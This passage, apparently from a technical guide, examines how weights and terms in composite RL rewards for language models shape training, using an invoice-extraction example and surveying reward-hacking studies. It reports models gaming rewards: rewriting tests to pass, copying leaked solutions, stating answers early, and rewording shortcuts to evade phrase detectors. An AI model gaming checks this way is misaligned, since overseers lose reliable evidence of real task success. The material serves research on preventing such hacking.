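The 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up giving negative answers nearly 100% of the time at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5. Only 2% to 3% of its answers were correct, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone. A smaller weight delayed the shift to negative answers but did not prevent it.

The outcome was the same at every weight, but the reason was not. About 3.6% of the answers from the policy trained on correctness alone were negative, which is enough to work out what it would earn under each reward:

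| Weight w | Policy that always answers with a negative number | Policy trained on correctness alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The two policies earn the same reward at a weight of about 0.23. Above that weight, negative answers earn more than this model's attempts at correct ones, so training produced the behaviour that the reward favours. Below it, the policy trained on correctness earns more, yet training still ended with negative answers. Li and colleagues attribute this to problems for which no sampled answer is correct, where standardisation gives a negative answer the same advantage however small its weight.

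The break-even weight depends on how capable the model is. A model that solved 80% of the problems would earn more from correct answers at any weight up to about 0.4. The same weights can therefore favour different behaviour in a weak model and a strong one, even before any effects of training.

A larger Qwen3 model, with four billion parameters, was little affected when the secondary term rewarded negative answers at a weight of 0.1. It solved 61.6% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 63.4% when trained on correctness alone. At equal weights, the figure fell to 4.1%. When the secondary term instead rewarded answers under 200 tokens, a weight of 0.1 was enough to shrink answers to nine tokens on average and reduce the share of problems solved to 21.3%.

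Brevity need not conflict with correctness. When Li and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, 33.2% of the same model's answers were both short and correct. Those answers alone would earn an average of 0.33 per output under the original reward with its weight of 0.1, but the policy trained on that reward earned only about 0.28. Again, the model could reach a better policy than the one training produced.

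### When the effect of a weight is predictable

Weights can also have the effect that theory predicts. With a penalty for drift, the reward enters the optimal policy as the factor exp(R/β), so adding two rewards multiplies their effects. If π1 is the optimal policy for one term, π2 is the optimal policy for another, and π0 is the starting model, the optimal policy for the first term plus w times the second is

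π ∝ π0·(π1/π0)·(π2/π0)ʷ

If training on accuracy alone doubles the odds that the model produces one invoice record rather than another, and training on format alone triples them, then a reward of accuracy plus half of format should multiply the odds by 2·√3, or about 3.5.

In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) use this formula to predict the result of training on a new combination of rewards without doing the training. For tool calls, they trained one 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on correctness and another on short reasoning. They combined the two models token by token and compared the result with models trained directly on correctness plus w times short reasoning, for several values of w. The combined model came close to the directly trained ones on both correctness and length. The researchers report that, for combined rewards in general, their prediction recovers most of the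 gain from training, often with errors comparable to those of a second training run.

This is evidence that training can come close to the optimum for a weighted sum, at least for these terms and with a drift penalty in the reward. The formula assumes that each single-term model has reached its own optimum, so it would have helped little with the Llama policies above, whose training stalled far from the best policy the model could reach.

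The formula also needs a correction when the training method discards the scale of the reward. In such runs, a model trained on several terms moved about as far from its starting point as a model trained on one, whatever the size of the reward. But the single-term models' changes partly cancelled when averaged, so the predicted policy stayed too close to the starting model. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore multiplied the combined change by a factor that restored it to the typical size of a single-term model's change.

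## How a policy can score well and miss the goal

In reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, the proxy reward rises during training, but the records do not improve and may get worse. The syntax-heavy Llama policy in the previous section is a different kind of failure, because its reward was also well below what the same model could reach. The easiest response to reward hacking is to change the reward weights, but this fixes only one of three causes that are often confused.

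### Weights, measures and missing terms

The weights may not match the trade-off the designer wants. This is why the empty but valid invoice record scores higher than the correct record without a wrapper when the weights are equal. The terms themselves are sound, and putting more weight on accuracy makes the correct record score higher.

A term can also be a poor measure of its target. Suppose the program counts the supplier as right if the reference name occurs anywhere in the field. A policy could then copy the whole letterhead there, including the address and bank details, and get full credit for a value that the accounting software can't match to any supplier. Similarity measures have the same weakness. Under the length ratio in *Think Inside the JSON*, a record can have the right length even if one field is too long and several others are missing. In Rombach and colleagues' study, Qwen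 drew nearly the same diagram for every process and lost only 0.02 on similarity to the reference.

The designer may also want something that no term measures. For example, an auditor needs to know which line of the invoice each value came from. One policy might name those lines in notes before the record, while another gives the same four values without notes. Both outputs get the same score on all four terms, but the auditor has to reread the invoice to trace the second policy's values.

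| Cause | Better output | Worse output | Terms on which the better output leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated weights | Right values, no wrapper | Every field null | Accuracy |
| Poor measure | Supplier's name | Whole letterhead in the supplier field | None |
| Missing term | Right values with their sources | Same values without sources | None |

The last column shows whether changing the weights can help. Positive weights can put the better output first only if it leads on at least one term, in which case a large enough weight on that term will do so. A designer can therefore check a few pairs of good and bad records by scoring them by hand before training with new weights. The same weights have to work for all the pairs, which may be impossible even when each pair can be fixed separately.

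A poor measure may still give the better record a slightly higher score, in which case changing its weight helps a little. Hu and Wu's reward has problems with both its weights and its content measure. A valid record with worthless content can earn 2.4 of 2.9 points. More weight on content would lower that share, but the content score would still count overlapping words.

When a term is missing, the designer has to add one, which can also be a poor measure. Suppose the policy must support each value with a quotation from the invoice, and the program checks that the quotation contains the value. A policy could pass this check by quoting the entire invoice for each value.

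In all three cases, the fault lies in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes such flaws from flaws in the training environment, which can let the model get around the task even if the scoring rule is reasonable. It adds that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment define the task together. *Maco-RL* (2026), on training agents for several kinds of task, gives an example from programming, where some environments still contained copies of the code the model was supposed to write. In one early run, the model recovered such code in 12.3% of all attempts on one set of tasks, and in 42.8% of the attempts that earned a reward. The researchers removed the leaks they found. An invoice collection would have a similar leak if the file names contained the supplier and the total, and renaming the files would fix it.

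### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is certain to be safe. Let J1 be a policy's average reward under the proxy and J2 its average under the true reward, which expresses the intended goal. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′)

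A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such policies exist, the two rewards are unhackable. A reward that gives every policy the same average is unhackable with any other reward, but it is trivial because it can't be used to train a policy.

For a model that produces one record per invoice, the main result follows from three premises:

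1. A policy's value is the average reward of its outputs, so a mixture of two policies has the corresponding mixture of their values.
2. All stochastic policies are available, including every such mixture.
3. Neither reward is trivial.

If the pair is unhackable, some policy must be best under both rewards and some policy must be worst under both. We can mix these two by using the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's value under each reward rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum.

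Any other policy therefore has the same proxy value as the mixture at some λ = α, and the same true value as the mixture at some λ = β. If α were smaller than β, a mixture with λ between them would have a higher proxy value than the policy and a lower true value, so the pair would be hackable. The same argument, reversed, rules out an α larger than β. So α equals β for every policy, and both rewards rank all policies identically. For a single invoice, the proxy must equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

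Skalse and colleagues prove this for finite environments in general, including those where mixing policies is more complicated. They also show that considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the problem, because each set still allows small policy changes in every direction.

### Two weightings of the same terms

Two rewards that weight the same terms differently form a hackable pair whenever their trade-off ratios differ and the terms can vary independently. Suppose the weights 4, 1, 0.5 and 1 express exactly what the accounts department wants, but the designer sets the accuracy weight to 2. Both sets of weights rank the five invoice outputs in the same order, so the error looks harmless.

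The disagreement shows up with a mixed policy. Suppose one policy produces the correct record without a wrapper 72% of the time and the empty record 28% of the time, while another always produces the record with the invented order number.

| Policy | Proxy, accuracy weight 2 | True reward, accuracy weight 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 72% right values without wrapper, 28% empty | 2.72 | 4.30 |
| Always the invented order number | 2.75 | 4.25 |

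Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy by 0.03 and lowers the true reward by 0.05.

If the true reward is a weighted sum of the same terms, wrong weights can also do only limited harm. Each term's average lies between 0 and 1, so it can change by at most 1. A policy change that raises the proxy can therefore lower the true reward by at most the sum of the errors in the weights, here 4 − 2 = 2. With an accuracy weight of 3.9 instead of 4, the limit would be 0.1. This limit does not apply to a poor measure or a missing term, because the true reward then depends on something the proxy's terms do not capture.

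The result is less severe for a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. One such set contains only the five policies that always produce one of the five invoice outputs. Weights of 1, 1, 0.5 and 1 give the correct record without a wrapper the same score as the record with the invented number, and otherwise keep the intended order. Switching between these five policies therefore can't raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

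Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a cleaning robot. If cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 point per room never scores a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy gives 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5). Likewise, the accuracy term for invoices will sometimes give the worse record a higher score if a correct total matters more than the supplier and the date combined.

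### Why hackable does not mean badly hacked

The definition counts every reversed pair of policies, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. It also counts policies that nobody needs to guard against because they have a low proxy value but a very high true value, such as an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, an example from Skalse and colleagues. They call their definition arguably too strict, and say that a hackable pair of reward functions is far from certain to lead to hacking.

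*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this caution. Its models have to combine given numbers to reach a target, and can edit both the file with the problem and the file that tests the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, so a model can earn it by rewriting the test. Of eight models trained with this proxy and a basic format reward, only two learned to cheat, while the other six improved at the actual task.

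*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a useful definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for the true reward. Its definition requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the outputs of a reference policy, such as the starting model. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition and notes that it is less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

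The two definitions can disagree about the invoice example if the illustrative starting model used earlier to show the drift penalty never produces the fully right record. Its average true reward, with weights of 4, 1, 0.5 and 1, is then 3.61. If the designer trains it with equal weights and no drift penalty, the best policy always invents an order number and has a true reward of 4.25. Because this is higher than 3.61, the proxy is not hackable under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. But the same model could have produced the right values without a wrapper, for a true reward of 5.

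A designer who cares about the missing 0.75 will find the less strict definition too forgiving. But for deciding whether training did any damage, comparing the policy with the starting model is more useful than asking whether some reversed pair exists. The theorem mainly shows that a designer can't establish that a policy is good from its proxy reward alone, and needs to test the finished policy in another way. Skalse and colleagues give similar advice about learned rewards.

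### What happens to goals outside the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when optimising some of the things that matter drives the others down. In their model, a person gives a robot a proxy and the robot changes the world to increase it. They assume the following:

- The person values several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
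- The attributes compete for a shared resource, so at the limit the robot can increase one only by reducing another.
- The proxy includes only some of the attributes and stays the same throughout.
- The robot optimises the proxy completely.

Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still increase the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy.

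This need not be bad, since the gains may be worth more than the losses. To show that the person eventually ends up worse off, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add two conditions. First, at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall very low. Second, any change to the world, taken far enough, must become impossible or undesirable. This happens, for example, when each further gain in an attribute is worth less and requires giving up more of the others. If the minimum for the attribute outside the proxy is low enough, the person's losses can be as large as we like.

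In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the proxy because the others are hard to measure. Overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair of attributes in the proxy.

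Some of these assumptions fit a JSON extractor well. The reward nearly always leaves something out, and it usually stays fixed during a training run. It is also reasonable to assume that more accurate and more traceable records are better.

The assumption of complete optimisation fits less well, because many training runs stop after a few hundred steps or penalise drift from the starting model. The theorem's unlimited losses don't carry over either, because traceability can't fall below zero. At zero, somebody has to reread the invoice, and a wrong payment can still be expensive.

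Competition for a shared resource is the hardest assumption to judge. Right values, valid syntax and a wrapper do not compete, since one record can have all three. But a length limit makes everything that uses tokens compete. Suppose the model has 100 tokens for notes. If it uses 60 to work out the values and 40 to name their sources, it gets 90% of the fields right. If it uses all 100 on the values, it gets 92% right. A reward for accuracy favours the second policy, however much the auditor values the sources. A length penalty has a similar effect, because naming sources then lowers the reward and does nothing to raise it.

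Without any competition, training may preserve an omitted property or lose it by accident, as in the earlier run that rewarded only format.

One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is for the robot to keep every attribute outside the proxy constant. If it can, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when the person's overall value does. For an extractor, a drift penalty is a rough substitute, because it discourages change in general but doesn't protect any particular property.

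The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly to include the attributes that matter most in the current state. This guarantees improvement only if the updates are frequent enough and, whenever the robot gives up one attribute, it uses the freed resource for another. Without the second condition, even a brief run could destroy an unlimited amount of something outside the proxy for a tiny gain, so the only safe choice would be to switch the robot off at once.

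### Two exploits in medical question answering

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed a model exploiting a simple composite reward in two ways. They trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters on about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The model had to reason inside one pair of tags and give the letter of its answer inside another. An output received −1 if its format was invalid, 0 if the format was valid but the answer was wrong, and 1 if the format was valid and the answer was correct.

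The model first learned the format, then became wordy, and then more concise. Later it began stating the answer at the start of its reasoning and cutting the rest short. After that, it put long step-by-step reasoning before the opening tag of the section meant for it. By the end, it had mostly returned to reasoning inside the tags, but some outputs still showed the exploits.

Stating the answer early is a case of a missing term. The reward had no term for the quality of the reasoning, so an answer that the model stated first and justified afterwards earned the same point as one that followed from careful reasoning. Putting the reasoning before the tags is a case of a poor measure, since the format check presumably accepted extra text before the first tag.

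The answers were still useful despite both exploits. The trained model was about as accurate as a supervised copy on questions from the same source, and about eight percentage points more accurate on health questions from a different benchmark. But the exploits hurt readers who want to check how the model reached its answer.

Changing the reward did not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues penalised wrong answers, accuracy fell slightly and the exploits became more common. When they penalised stating the answer early, the model worded it differently. Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger models, or models with prior fine-tuning, might behave better.

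### Adding penalties for known exploits

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, added one penalty for each exploit:

R = 1.0·B − 0.5·P − 0.3·S

B is the score for the answer and its format. P penalises reasoning that gives away the answer. To calculate P, the program turns the text between the thinking tags into a vector and compares it with the vectors of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, that similarity becomes the penalty. S is a fixed penalty for writing more than a set number of words before the opening tag.

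The weights impose a large penalty on a detected shortcut. If the reasoning has a similarity of 0.8 to one of the phrases, the reward falls by 0.4. To offset that loss, the shortcut must raise the chance of a right answer by at least 40 percentage points.

However, the published formula for B gives no value for a right answer in the wrong format, which the model produces when it reasons outside the tags and answers correctly. The formula covers only the other three cases: 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. If the program gives a right answer in the wrong format the full point and S is 1, the total is 0.7, well above the 0 for a wrong answer with perfect format. If the program gives it −1, the model never gains from the exploit.

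Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two models with three billion parameters on 1,000 medical exam questions. They tested the models on 200 questions from the same dataset and 200 health questions from another. The hacking rate is the share of outputs in which the program detected either exploit.

| Model | Accuracy, same dataset | Hacking rate, same dataset | Accuracy, other dataset | Hacking rate, other dataset |
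|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, untrained | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2, without penalties | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, with penalties | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Qwen 2.5, untrained | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5, without penalties | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5, with penalties | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

For Qwen, the hacking rate fell sharply on both datasets. Llama's results are much less clear. On the original dataset, the rate fell from 0.11 to 0.06, a difference of ten answers, and the untrained model had a lower rate than either trained version. On the other dataset, the rate rose from 0.32 to 0.36. With 200 questions, chance could explain either change.

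The comparison also may not isolate the effect of the penalties. The paper says that the models without penalties had reinforcement learning for correct answers, but its description of their training covers only supervised fine-tuning. If they had no reinforcement learning, the differences may come partly from reinforcement learning itself rather than from the penalties.

A more basic problem is that the same detectors set the penalty and measured the hacking rate. If a model learns to give away the answer in words that the detectors don't recognise, the penalty and the measured rate both fall even though the behaviour continues. Zhang and colleagues had seen a model do this. The results therefore show that the models learned to avoid triggering the detectors, but not how often they still gave away the answer.

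A further test with different thresholds suggests that the penalty on words before the opening tag had most of the effect. About 13% of outputs had too many words there without the penalties, and 2% did with them. The detector for early answers flagged at most 1% of outputs in either case. It may have missed many early answers, because a long passage that opens with the answer need not resemble a short phrase as a whole, whereas counting the words before a tag is less prone to error.

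The other checks in the paper do little to settle the question. Two language models that judged 50 samples agreed moderately on accuracy, but their scores for reward hacking had a correlation of 0. Fifteen people made 150 comparisons between the Llama model trained with penalties and the untrained one. The paper reports that they chose the trained model more than five times as often, with a chi-square statistic of 13.36. With 150 judgements and four possible answers, that ratio would give a statistic of at least 27, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The comparison also cannot show what the penalties added to the fine-tuning, because it did not include a model fine-tuned without them.

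### Whether one exploit replaces another

Zhang and colleagues' failed penalty suggests that a model may find a new exploit after each new penalty. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, found a similar pattern in simulated institutions, where they rewarded models for good outcomes under rules with known loopholes. Whenever a model found a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and gave zero reward for breaking that rule. With longer training, the models kept finding loopholes, and some later strategies reused the old mechanism but reworded it to appear to comply with the new rule. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring by up to 20 delayed the discovery of the first loophole but hardly reduced the share of loopholes that the models eventually found.

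The experiment with larger penalties is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training program ranked the permitted outputs in each group and based much of the reward on the ranks. If a penalty already puts an output last, making the penalty 20 times as large has little further effect. Liu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate the outcomes, and they present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world harm.

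Khalifa and colleagues found that penalties for cheating can work. They first fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked examples, about 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 96% of its answers. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty p of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The reward was 1 for solving the problem, 1 − p for passing the test without a correct solution, and 0 for failing the test.

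All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and the share of problems the model really solved recovered and kept rising. Larger penalties worked better. Even with the largest, cheating still earned more than failing, so training would still reinforce cheating on problems the model couldn't solve, which may be why some cheating remained.

The penalties also reduced a different exploit. On programming problems outside the training data, the model could cheat by copying the expected results of the visible tests into its code. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share with such shortcuts fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another as the penalty increased. If penalising one exploit always led to another, these shares should have stayed the same or risen. The evidence comes from one model, though, and a language model identified the shortcuts, with moderate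 to substantial agreement with human judges.

The detectors probably explain much of the difference between these results. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating always requires changing one of the files, so comparing the files before and after catches every version of it. A detector that looks for phrases catches only the wordings its designer thought of, and the model can produce many others. For invoices, checking against the reference value is close to the file comparison, while searching the model's notes for suspicious wording is much closer to the phrase detector.

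A reward term that encourages a behaviour can also create a new exploit. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) trains models to read charts and return their data as JSON tables. When the researchers added a reward for longer reasoning to the other terms, smaller models that did not yet reason reliably could suddenly collapse early in training and never recover. They therefore made the length reward gradually push the models towards longer reasoning.

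Removing the source of an exploit can work better than penalising the exploit. When Khalifa and colleagues deleted the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any penalty. Prompts that forbade changing the tests also reduced cheating, but the share of problems solved fell to zero with the stricter wording.

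In *Maco-RL*, a language model penalised invalid tool calls too lightly, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward. The researchers made the checks stricter, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt at its first malformed call with a reward of zero. Training then remained stable for the next 100 steps. Malformed calls are good candidates for this last rule because they are easy to define and hard to disguise, but the researchers made the changes together, so the rule may not be the only reason training stabilised.

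## Ways of choosing and adjusting the weights

Even when every term measures the right thing, the designer has to decide how much weight to give each one. The four main methods for doing this require different kinds of knowledge.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sample outputs | A few outputs in the desired order | The reward puts those outputs in that order | Outputs nobody thought to include |
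| Sweep the weights | Many training runs and a separate measure of quality | The chosen policy exists, with known scores | Noise between runs, and rewards with many terms |
| Set a requirement | A failure rate the designer can accept | If the multiplier settles, failures stay within the limit on average | Requirements the model cannot meet |
| Change weights during training | A schedule or an update rule | Nothing in general | Schedules that misjudge what the model learns first |

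### Weights from a ranking of outputs

Suppose the accounts department ranks the five invoice outputs in the order of their numbers. From the totals worked out earlier, positive weights produce this order if

wf < 0.25·(wa + wh) and wh < 2·wa

The table shows one set of weights that meets both conditions and one that does not.

| Output | Weights 2, 1, 0.5, 3 | Weights 1, 1, 0.5, 3 |
|---|---|---|
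| 1. Fully right | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 2. Right values, no wrapper | 3 | 2 |
| 3. Invented order number | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 4. Every field null | 2 | 1.75 |
| 5. Does not parse | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the accuracy weight differs between the columns. In the last column, the penalty for invented content is three times the accuracy weight, so the empty record overtakes the record with three correct values.

The ranking therefore rules out a guessing threshold of 75%, which needs the same penalty of 3·wa. A department that wants both the ranking and the threshold has to change the form of the reward. It is useful to discover such a conflict before paying for a training run.

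These five outputs put no useful limit on the validity weight, wv, but a sixth record can. Suppose it has four right values but adds a currency field that the schema forbids. Its total is wa + wf, and the empty record's is 0.25·wa + wv + wf. If the receiving program rejects the extra field, the department may prefer the empty record. The reward ranks the empty record higher only if wv > 0.75·wa, so with an accuracy weight, wa, of 4, the validity weight must exceed 3.

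Many weightings satisfy the same ranking of outputs, but they can order policies that produce a mixture of outputs differently. Asking the department to compare batches narrows the choice. For example, it might choose between 100 correct records without wrappers and a batch of 95 perfect records and five empty ones. The missing wrappers lower the average reward per record by wf, and the empty records lower it by 0.05·0.75·wa. If the department prefers the batch without wrappers, wf must be below 0.0375·wa. With an accuracy weight of 4, that limit is 0.15, so the format weight of 0.5 used so far would be too high.

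The samples usually come from a model that has not yet been trained on the reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* examines a similar problem with rewards learned from data. These can have a low error on their data and still produce a poor policy, mainly because optimisation changes which outputs the policy produces. A sufficiently low error rules this out, but a handful of ranked invoices is unlikely to achieve that. The designer can repeat the ranking with outputs from a partly trained policy, which may contain new kinds of mistakes.

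### Sweeping the weights

In a sweep, the designer trains a policy for each of several weightings, plots the policies' scores on the separate terms, and chooses one from the Pareto front. The resulting scores reflect the effects of training, which a ranking of outputs leaves out.

The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of terms. Four weights have three independent ratios. Trying four values of each ratio gives 64 weightings, or 192 training runs with three random seeds for each.

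Training runs need to be repeated because identical rewards can produce quite different policies. Suppose accuracy across repeated runs has a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two averages of five runs then has a standard deviation of 2·√(2/5), or about 1.3 points, so a gap of less than about 3 points could easily be due to chance.

Choosing the highest score also favours lucky runs. If all 64 weightings were equally good and each had a single run, the winner would score nearly 5 points above the average. The designer should therefore repeat training with the winning weighting and new seeds, and report only those results.

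The best weights may also depend on the training settings. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. Their reward combined accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and they tried three fixed weightings in each of two experiments. The table shows averages over the checkpoints (saved versions of the model) on each run's Pareto front.

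| Weight for accuracy | First experiment: accuracy | First experiment: tokens | Second experiment: accuracy | Second experiment: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 701 | 83.6% | 831 |
| 0.33 | 83.2% | 687 | 83.0% | 861 |
| 0.25 | 83.7% | 650 | 83.5% | 842 |

Halving the accuracy weight hardly changed accuracy in either experiment. Answer length varied by at most 51 tokens between weightings, but by 130 to 192 tokens between experiments. The second experiment appears to have used a different learning-rate schedule, no drift penalty and almost no limit on the size of each policy update. These settings probably affected the results more than the weights did.

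### Trial and error

Most designers try a reward, look at the trained policy and change whatever seems wrong, rather than running a full sweep. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way.

The researchers studied the consequences in a small grid world. An agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Because the real goal is a count of steps, the researchers could measure how well any reward served it.

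In one study, researchers trained agents with 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' success, then repeated the ranking after changing one training setting. The rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. For 107 rewards written by people, the correlations between pairs of learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

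One reward scored about 232,000 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. The researchers had picked it because the gap was so large, so some of the gap was probably luck. When they ran each algorithm 30 more times, the gap was smaller but still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000, judging from the published bounds.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 experts an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. 83% wrote a reward that was valid when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% wrote one that also worked when they were in opposite corners. The other experts' rewards would have produced the wrong behaviour even with perfect training. A designer who tests weights only on clean, four-field invoices could similarly choose weights that fail on other invoices.

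A common cause was ranking the agent's states from worst to best and giving each a matching number. One expert gave 0.3 points for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under this reward stayed at the water and kept drinking. Ranking whole invoice records avoids the problem because each record receives one total. If an agent earns a reward for each tool call, however, the designer has to add up the rewards over the whole attempt. Ten valid but useless calls at 0.3 points each would earn 3 points, which is more than a 1-point reward for completing the task.

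Of the 22 experts whose rewards the researchers could assess for overfitting, 68% had earlier tried a reward that clearly beat their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test makes overfitting easier to find, because each discarded reward gave an expert three chances to fail and the researchers ignored the algorithm settings the expert had chosen. The experiment also used a grid world, which is very different from a language model.

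Even so, the results are a good reason to retune the weights after changing the algorithm. If a designer has tuned the weights for plain GRPO, switching on separate normalisation for each term may lower the score, even if the new method would do better with weights tuned for it. A comparison of two algorithms is fairer if both get the same amount of tuning.

### Replacing a weight with a requirement

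An accounts department may not know how much validity is worth compared with accuracy, but it may know that it can accept 2% invalid records. The designer can then maximise the other terms subject to that limit. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, takes the place of the validity weight, and training alternates between two updates:

1. The optimiser improves the policy on wa·A + wf·F − wh·H − λ·I, where I is 1 for an invalid output and 0 otherwise.
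2. The program measures the share of invalid outputs, c, compares it with the limit, d, and sets λ to max(0, λ + η·(c − d)).

The number η sets the size of each step. Suppose d is 0.02, η is 5 and λ starts at 1. If 12% of outputs are invalid, λ becomes 1 + 5·(0.12 − 0.02) = 1.5. If 7% are invalid at the next update, λ becomes 1.5 + 5·(0.07 − 0.02) = 1.75. Once the invalid share falls below 2%, λ starts to fall.

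λ falls slowly because the failure rate can be far above the limit but never more than two percentage points below it. Here, λ can drop by at most 0.1 per update, so reversing the first step's increase of 0.5 would take at least five updates, even if no outputs were invalid.

Since I = 1 − V, subtracting λ·I is the same as adding λ·V, apart from a constant, so the method sets the validity weight automatically. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a fixed penalty weight and shows that it acts as a Lagrange multiplier that never changes.

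Researchers used such limits long before applying them to language models. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, cite two earlier applications to language models. Moskovitz and colleagues set thresholds for the components of a combined reward in 2023, and Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF maximises reward subject to limits on safety-related costs. Girgis and colleagues apply the method to GRPO with pass-or-fail costs, so each threshold is the largest share of outputs allowed to fail.

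### What a requirement guarantees

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) limits how often agents exceed their budget. It states that the failure rate equals this limit if the multiplier settles at a positive value below its upper cap, and is at or below the limit if the multiplier settles at 0. In the second case, the policy meets the limit without any extra reward for doing so.

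The guarantee applies to an average, so a policy with 2% invalid records might still fail on every invoice from one supplier. The budget-aware agents have a separate multiplier for each budget, and an invoice model could similarly have one for each large supplier.

A pass-or-fail requirement can also select a policy that a weighted sum would not. In the earlier example with five styles of notes, no weighted sum favoured the one-line note, which had an accuracy of 0.68 and a compactness of 0.8. Suppose the designer requires an average compactness of 0.75. The best policy writes no notes 37.5% of the time and short reasoning 62.5% of the time, for an average accuracy of 0.75. If instead 98% of outputs must each have a compactness of at least 0.75, short reasoning does not pass, so the best policy writes the one-line note 98% of the time.

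The program estimates the failure rate from a limited number of outputs. In a batch of 256, a true rate of 2% means about five failures, but chance alone can easily produce two or nine. A small η, or an average over several batches, keeps the multiplier from following this noise.

In plain GRPO, a large multiplier, like a large validity weight, shrinks the influence of the other terms. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each term first and apply the multipliers afterwards. They report more stable training but acknowledge that this method does not exactly preserve the original objective.

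The work on budget-aware agents instead leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because the division changes the gradient. With or without the division, the multiplier can settle at a positive value only when the measured failure rate equals the limit. The choice has more effect on whether training finds the best policy within that limit.

### Results with language models

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows the multiplier working as intended. The researchers started with a language model trained at a fixed multiplier of 2, then trained it for 20 more steps of 16 examples each while the multiplier was updated automatically. The multiplier rose while the model's harmfulness score exceeded the limit and fell once the score was below it. Loosening the limit made the model more helpful but also more harmful.

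They set the limit to 1.495 because it balanced the two well. Such a threshold is as hard to interpret as a weight, since the harmfulness score comes from another model and has no natural unit. A requirement has a much clearer advantage over a weight when it applies to validity, where 98% is easy to understand.

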